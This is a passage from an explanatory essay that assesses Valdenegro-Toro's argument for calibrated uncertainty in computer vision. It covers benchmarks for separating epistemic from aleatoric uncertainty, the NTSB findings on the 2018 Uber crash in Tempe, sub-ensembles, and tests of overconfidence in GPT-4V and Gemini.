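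This is a strong argument against treating the two as the same thing, but the experiment proves less than Li and colleagues suggest. Only the last layer was Bayesian, and enough data will determine the weights of a single layer on top of fixed features. In a full network, some weights may matter only for images that the training set never includes. Young's coin-flip example, in which no amount of data from one place reduces the uncertainty about another, shows that epistemic uncertainty doesn't have to shrink everywhere. Li and colleagues are right that epistemic uncertainty isn't guaranteed to be high on an unfamiliar image. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* likewise objects to Kendall and Gal's statement that epistemic uncertainty increases for examples outside the training data, because its behavior there depends on the model.

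*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) gives a more direct reason for doubt. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested 19 uncertainty methods, 18 of them on ImageNet. For OOD detection, they mixed ordinary photographs with artificially degraded ones. Among the methods that sample or model many predictions, the best was a low-compute ensemble in which several output layers share one network. But it did no better than an ordinary network when they used the epistemic part of its entropy split as the warning signal, instead of the summary that worked best. Degraded photographs of familiar objects are an imperfect test, since blur removes detail and so raises aleatoric uncertainty as well, but the epistemic part is still the quantity that Valdenegro-Toro's argument relies on.

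Valdenegro-Toro partly anticipates this problem. He lists as a future challenge that methods with high-quality epistemic uncertainty can still fail on some OOD inputs, and he cites evidence that uncertainty estimates get worse as images degrade. He also says that the poor approximations in practical Bayesian networks have led researchers to build OOD detectors that do not use uncertainty. These admissions are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with the word "only" in his demand.

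Manchingal and Cuzzolin defend the broader idea in a 2025 paper, *Position*, which is separate from the critique with the same short title. They argue that a model must represent its own ignorance to cope with data it has never seen. In their example, an ordinary network misclassified difficult photographs of a pelican and a pug with 87% and 95% confidence. Their uncertainty-aware network also misclassified both, but with no more than 33% confidence. The lower confidence is an advantage, but pelicans and pugs are both ImageNet classes, so the example concerns errors on hard images rather than the detection of unfamiliar ones. They also report that their network detects OOD inputs better than ensembles and Bayesian networks do.

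They only partly support Valdenegro-Toro, because they reject the Bayesian networks he recommends. They think averaging over weights hides ignorance. A Bayesian model may give every number on a roulette wheel the same probability either because the wheel is known to be fair or because nothing is known about it. They prefer to predict a set of probability distributions, which is wide when little is known. Their criticism holds for the averaged prediction, as in the top two rows of the table above, but splitting the entropy can still distinguish those rows.

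Li and colleagues consider a more direct remedy, an extra class for "anything else". They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes. The remedy works when a developer can predict what kinds of foreign images will turn up, which nobody can do for a self-driving car.

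### Can the two kinds be separated?

Separate estimates would be useful because the two kinds of uncertainty need different responses. In de Jong and colleagues' example, a clear picture of an unfamiliar object should go to a person, who may recognize it. If something blocks the view of the object, a person can't help much either, so the system should take another picture.

In the 2021 paper, Valdenegro-Toro calls separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty an important issue and says that some methods can do it. A year later, he and Saromo Mori were less optimistic. They expected every method to give the same aleatoric estimate, since aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the data, but the estimates differed. The estimates were also unreliable outside the training range. On their test curve, the true noise kept growing beyond the last training point, while the ensemble's aleatoric estimate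 stayed flat. The Flipout method gave almost no epistemic uncertainty even when it misclassified a face. Ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty best overall.

Mucsányi and colleagues found much worse results at a larger scale. They applied the entropy split to the twelve methods in their benchmark that allow it, and compared how the two estimates ranked the ImageNet photographs. The rank correlations were between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

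De Jong and colleagues reply that correlation is the wrong test, because two accurate estimates should rise together if noisy images are also less familiar. They propose changing one kind of uncertainty at a time and checking whether only the matching estimate changes. Training on a smaller share of the data should raise only the epistemic estimate, and randomly changing some training labels should raise only the aleatoric one.

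An ImageNet ensemble trained from scratch passed half of this test. Its epistemic estimate, the one Valdenegro-Toro needs, closely followed the loss of accuracy as the training set shrank (correlation 0.97) and hardly responded to the changed labels. Its aleatoric estimate responded to both changes. However, when de Jong and colleagues started the members of an ensemble from the same pretrained network, the two estimates became almost impossible to tell apart. This matters in practice because starting from a pretrained network is common and, as Roschewitz and colleagues found, improves calibration. Mucsányi and colleagues also used pretrained networks, which may explain part of the disagreement.

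Neither experiment included foreign images, so even complete success would not have shown that the epistemic estimate detects them. De Jong and colleagues, who include Valdenegro-Toro, also caution that their test assesses whole datasets and can't guarantee a correct split for any single image. They conclude that separated uncertainties are "not ready to be trusted out-of-the-box", a considerably more cautious position than Valdenegro-Toro took in 2021.

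*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* explains why the split can go wrong even when the arithmetic is right. The aleatoric term is supposed to be the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, but developers estimate it from the model they have, and the estimate can be far off. In the top row of the table, the aleatoric term is 0.47 bits, but if more data showed that the label really was a coin flip, a full bit would remain. The paper recommends deriving the measure of uncertainty from the decision the system has to make and how serious each mistake would be.

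Some recent methods similarly compute the two estimates separately instead of using one formula for both. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, from ICLR Blogposts, describes how they check whether an image is too far from the training data, compute the classifier's uncertainty about the label, and abstain if either value is too high. Mucsányi and colleagues tried combining an ordinary network's uncertainty with the distance between an image's features and those of the training classes. The two values had a rank correlation of only 0.15, so they carried different information. But the distance helps detect unfamiliar inputs only if the features separate them from the training classes. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and used this kind of distance to detect dogs, the AUROC was 54%, barely better than guessing, because training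 hadn't required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

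## Acting on uncertainty, and what followed the paper

An uncertainty estimate protects people only if a system acts on it. Usually, the system uses a prediction if its uncertainty is below a set threshold, and otherwise abstains, warns the user or hands the case to a person. *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing* lists acting on uncertainty among the field's long-term challenges. Valdenegro-Toro's ideal is a self-driving car that returns control to a human when its perception is too uncertain.

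### Setting the threshold

If confidence is calibrated, the developer can calculate the threshold from the loss W caused by a wrong answer and the loss H caused by a handover. At confidence p, answering has an expected loss of (1 − p)W. The system should answer only if this is less than H, which means that p must exceed 1 − H/W. If a mistake is 20 times as bad as a handover, the threshold is 95%. If the model is overconfident and only 80% of its answers at 95% confidence are right, it makes four times as many errors at the threshold as the developer planned for.

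A developer who uses entropy to flag unfamiliar images has to choose the threshold from examples, because entropy is not a probability of error. In *Deep Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Image Classification*, Valdenegro-Toro (2019) trained networks on pictures of house numbers and tested them on small photographs of animals and vehicles. For an ensemble of 15 networks, entropy averaged 0.13 on the house numbers and 1.67 on the animals and vehicles, so a threshold between the two would catch most of the unfamiliar photographs.

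Acting on uncertainty is harder when unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose that one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar and that the threshold lets 95% of familiar images pass without an alarm. Even if the system catches every unfamiliar image, it will raise about 50 false alarms for each real one. A radiologist might tolerate this for a while, but a car that braked for every alarm would be undriveable.

### The breast cancer ensemble

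Valdenegro-Toro cites a system that Google researchers published in 2020 as an example of one that has an uncertainty estimate but does not use it. The system looks for breast cancer in X-ray images (mammograms). He describes it as an ensemble of three object detectors and says their disagreement could have given a physician additional information.

The description is only partly right. One model analysed individual lesions, another each breast, and the third the full case. Each gave the case a cancer risk score between 0 and 1, and the system averaged the three. He is right that averaging discards information. Scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 have the same average as scores of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.8, but only the second set includes a high risk score.

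The meaning of the disagreement is less clear. Valdenegro-Toro's own criterion for epistemic uncertainty is an ensemble of separately trained networks with the same architecture. Models that work at different levels may disagree simply because a lesion is obvious up close but hard to see in the whole image. Wide disagreement might still have been a useful warning, but someone would first have to check whether the system made more mistakes in those cases.

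There was also no physician to warn, because the researchers ran the system on old mammograms. They compared its output with the decisions radiologists had made at the time and, in a separate test, with those of six radiologists who read the images without it. They did consider acting on the averaged score by setting cut-offs that would prioritize high-risk cases and dismiss low-risk ones. They also estimated that the system could make a second reading unnecessary in 88% of British screening cases, with similar accuracy. British screening already acts on disagreement, although between radiologists instead of networks. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and if they disagree, the case goes to arbitration.

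### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. Valdenegro-Toro cites the crash to show what can happen when an object detector misses something because the situation was not in its training set.

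The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives quite a different account. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
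|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

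Each time the label changed, the system discarded the woman's earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber had also not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's observed movement, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

The system used the label "other" for unknown objects that did not fit its classes, and it applied this label four seconds before it detected an emergency. But it treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. This looks much more like Valdenegro-Toro's third mistake, failing to act on uncertainty, than like a failure to detect the object. The repeated changes in the object's label were also a sign of uncertainty, although not a calibrated one.

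The system had enough time to act. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the label had already changed twice, and the car was about 74 metres from the point of collision, travelling at 45 miles per hour. Steady braking at about 2.7 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in that distance, and the system could brake at up to 7. It is harder to say whether the system should have braked then, because labels may also change repeatedly for harmless objects.

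Uber was worried about false alarms, so when its system finally recognized an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second to check that the hazard was real or let the operator take over. It did not alert her during that second. Because even the hardest braking it allowed could no longer prevent the collision, it then sounded an alert and began only a gradual slowdown.

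Handing over to a person did not work either. The operator had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one. It also describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. This is a serious problem for Valdenegro-Toro's ideal case, because the better the car drives, the less ready its supervisor will be to take over. A handover therefore has to come early, or the car has to be able to stop by itself.

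The statement of probable cause does not mention training data, and pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks were foreseeable. Uber's operators had encountered such pedestrians on the road, and operator training covered them. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking cannot prevent a collision. Neither change requires an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The crash supports Valdenegro-Toro's advice to act on uncertainty, but it is weak evidence for his claim that applications need a particular kind of estimate.

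### What uncertainty costs

Valdenegro-Toro thinks the biggest barrier to adoption is the amount of computation required. Dropout sampling and ensembles need N runs per image, which takes N times the computation of a single network. An ensemble also multiplies the computation for training and the memory for storing the weights. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which five networks did significantly better than one, while going beyond ten brought little more, so a developer should expect to need about five.

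Five times the computation may be too much for a drone or a car, which must process each image in a fraction of a second on limited hardware. But it is a poor reason to omit uncertainty estimates when a hospital has minutes or hours to analyse a scan. Valdenegro-Toro's survey table lists computational demands as a challenge for ten of the sixteen applications, but not for breast cancer detection, cell tracking or COVID-19 detection from chest X-rays. Something else must explain why those systems lack uncertainty estimates. He also blames the poor quality of practical approximations to Bayesian networks, but ensembles were available as an alternative.

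His 2019 paper proposes the sub-ensemble, a version of the ensemble that needs less computation. The developer trains one complete network and freezes its early layers, called the trunk, then trains several copies of the remaining layers on top of it, each from different random starting weights. For each new image, the system runs the trunk and each copy once, then averages the predictions. If the trunk takes 80% of a single network's computation, a sub-ensemble of five needs 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as much computation as that network, while a full ensemble of five needs 5 times as much.

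Valdenegro-Toro reports that sub-ensembles needed 1.5 to 2.5 times less computation than full ensembles on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 15 times less on the house-number images. The largest reductions came from copying only the final layers, but adding more of these copies barely improved the quality of the probabilities. The versions whose probabilities were nearly as good as a full ensemble's needed 2 to 5 times less computation. He based these figures on counts of arithmetic operations and left measuring actual running times for later.

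He also tested how well entropy separated house numbers from unfamiliar photographs, using the AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Members | Sub-ensemble | Full ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.655 | 0.787 |
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.986 |
| 10 | 0.971 | 0.994 |
| 15 | 0.973 | 0.996 |

This is better evidence for his position than the Hendrycks and Gimpel paper he cited in 2021, because it shows that several networks together detect unfamiliar images far better than one. The comparison is rough, though, because with one member both methods are an ordinary network, so the gap between 0.655 and 0.787 must come from differences between training runs. House numbers and photographs of animals are also easy to tell apart.

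Sharing a trunk has a drawback that the test may not reveal. If the trunk extracts nearly the same features from a horse as from a dog, every copy of the later layers receives the same misleading input, and they may all output "dog". Valdenegro-Toro found that the error of a sub-ensemble depended strongly on the error of the network that supplied its trunk. He suggested designing and training the trunk more carefully.

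An even cheaper option did well in a study of depth estimation, the task of working out how far away each point in a photograph is. Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models*, added five uncertainty methods, including sub-ensembles and dropout sampling, to a large pretrained model called DepthAnythingV2. They tested them on indoor scenes, streets, household objects and aerial images. The method they found most promising makes the network output a variance σ² along with its predicted distance μ. For a true distance y, training minimizes

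½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

A large variance reduces the penalty for a wrong distance but adds a penalty of its own. For an error of 2 metres, the sum of the two penalties is smallest when the variance is 4, the square of the error. The network therefore learns to output a large variance for the kinds of pixels where it tends to make large errors. Landgraf and colleagues report reliable uncertainty estimates, with accuracy, training time and running time similar to those of the unmodified model.

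This is aleatoric uncertainty in Valdenegro-Toro's classification. The network learns its variance from errors on the training images, so the variance need not rise on a scene unlike any of them. Following his rule strictly would mean rejecting the method as an example of his second mistake, using an unsuitable estimate. His objection holds for a robot that may end up anywhere, but rejecting the method would be a pity for a robot that works in one warehouse, since a warning about difficult pixels that takes no extra effort is much better than none.

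### Simulators, metrics and openness

In the 2021 paper, Valdenegro-Toro also calls for simulators that label their images with uncertainty and can stage accidents, fires and other scenes too dangerous to film. A simulator could provide good labels for aleatoric uncertainty, because its developer controls how much noise or fog hides an object, but it could not provide a universal label for epistemic uncertainty, which depends on what a particular model has learned. It could still supply unfamiliar scenes for testing, as long as the model responds to the content of the scene, such as a fire, and not to the artificial look of the image.

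The Tempe investigation illustrates why Valdenegro-Toro wants simulators to include sensor uncertainty. Uber had disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking while its own system was driving. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its braking would have avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. But Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so its simulation left out this uncertainty. A British research centre supported Volvo's finding more convincingly by testing a real car with a motorized dummy on a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

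Valdenegro-Toro wants researchers to report uncertainty metrics whenever they publish a new model, and developers to disclose their architectures, training settings and datasets. Disclosing datasets is especially important because nobody can tell whether an image is out of distribution without knowing the distribution. Even the breast cancer system's developers, who described their methods in detail, did not release their training code, saying it depended too heavily on internal tools.

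Valdenegro-Toro predicted that regulators would probably require this information to certify AI systems in public spaces, such as autonomous vehicles. That would have been a large change from American practice in 2019. According to the NTSB, federal guidance on automated vehicles was voluntary, and developers did not have to submit a safety assessment. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing. The NTSB found that the state's insufficient oversight contributed to the crash, but its concern was how companies manage risk during tests, which is broader than what data they train on.

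### Reception and adoption

The paper won the best paper award at its workshop, which had ten papers. In its announcement of the award, DFKI called the lack of calibrated uncertainty "primarily a safety issue". This describes the paper's argument fairly, but DFKI was not an independent judge because it employed Valdenegro-Toro.

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, cite the survey as showing that most computer vision applications use no uncertainty estimation. Sixteen hand-picked examples cannot establish that, and Valdenegro-Toro is repeating his own claim. Other researchers have made some use of his technical work. Landgraf and colleagues included sub-ensembles among their five methods, and *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also cites them.

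Developers in medical imaging now have tools for estimating uncertainty. Ziaee and Ovens (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation*, reviewed research published mainly between 2021 and early 2025 and found a wide choice of methods. These include several probabilistic versions of U-Net, the segmentation network that Valdenegro-Toro's survey faulted for having no uncertainty estimate.

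Hospitals probably do not yet use uncertainty estimates routinely, judging by the problems Ziaee and Ovens describe. They still list computing demands and the lack of standard metrics, both of which Valdenegro-Toro raised in 2021. They add that people without technical training must be able to understand a map of uncertain pixels, and that hospitals need to validate how such maps fit into their work. Their review covers research papers, so it cannot show how many hospitals use these estimates.

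Ziaee and Ovens also disagree, in effect, with the word "only" in Valdenegro-Toro's demand. They conclude that no method is best everywhere and that the choice should depend on what the clinician will do with the estimate. A fast single-network method may be enough for a quick quality check, even if it captures epistemic uncertainty incompletely, while safety-critical work without time pressure may justify an ensemble. This rule seems more sensible because it fits the method to the decision.

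### Asking a model how sure it is

A user can ask a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, to state its confidence along with its answer. That number is part of the generated text, not a softmax output read from the network, so its calibration needs a separate test.

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro ran such a test in December 2023 on two then-new models, OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro Vision. They asked deliberately difficult questions about 39 photographs from Japan, such as how many objects a picture shows or where it was taken. The photographs came from private collections, so the exact images were not in the models' training data. Both models were overconfident, Gemini Pro Vision more so. When asked for a 95% confidence interval for the number of lamps in a picture with 23, GPT-4V answered 12 to 22 and Gemini Pro Vision answered 15 to 19. For a picture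 of five octopuses, GPT-4V answered one and Gemini Pro Vision answered two, both with 100% confidence.

To show the direction of the error, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro introduced the net calibration error, which averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, keeping their signs. It is the older measure from psychology with the sign reversed, so it needs no bins. Their printed formula divides by the number of bins instead of the number of predictions, but the results in their tables match the correct formula.

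The same study tested language models on text, where the task affected whether they were overconfident or underconfident. GPT-4 was underconfident when it judged whether sentences were positive or negative, with 92% accuracy and an average confidence of 78.5%. On mathematical word problems, GPT-3.5 was right 25% of the time, with an average confidence of 99.8%. The general claim about overconfidence in the study's title is therefore too broad, like the similar claim in the 2021 paper. The 39 hard questions are also too few to show how the two vision models would do on ordinary ones.

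One answer from GPT-4V came close to what Valdenegro-Toro had asked for in 2021. When given an image of a large flock of birds in flight, it responded that an exact count was not feasible and gave a confidence of 0%. Gemini Pro Vision answered 100 birds with 80% confidence. The reference answer was more than 100, with the exact number hard to count. Declining was reasonable, but calibration alone is a poor way to score refusals. If they count as wrong answers, a model that refused every question with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but useless.

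These models are long out of date, but overconfidence persists in newer ones, according to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. The amount of computation that uncertainty estimates require is also still a concern. *Pinocchio* (2026), which cites Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, is about fast uncertainty estimates for language models whose internal workings the user cannot inspect.
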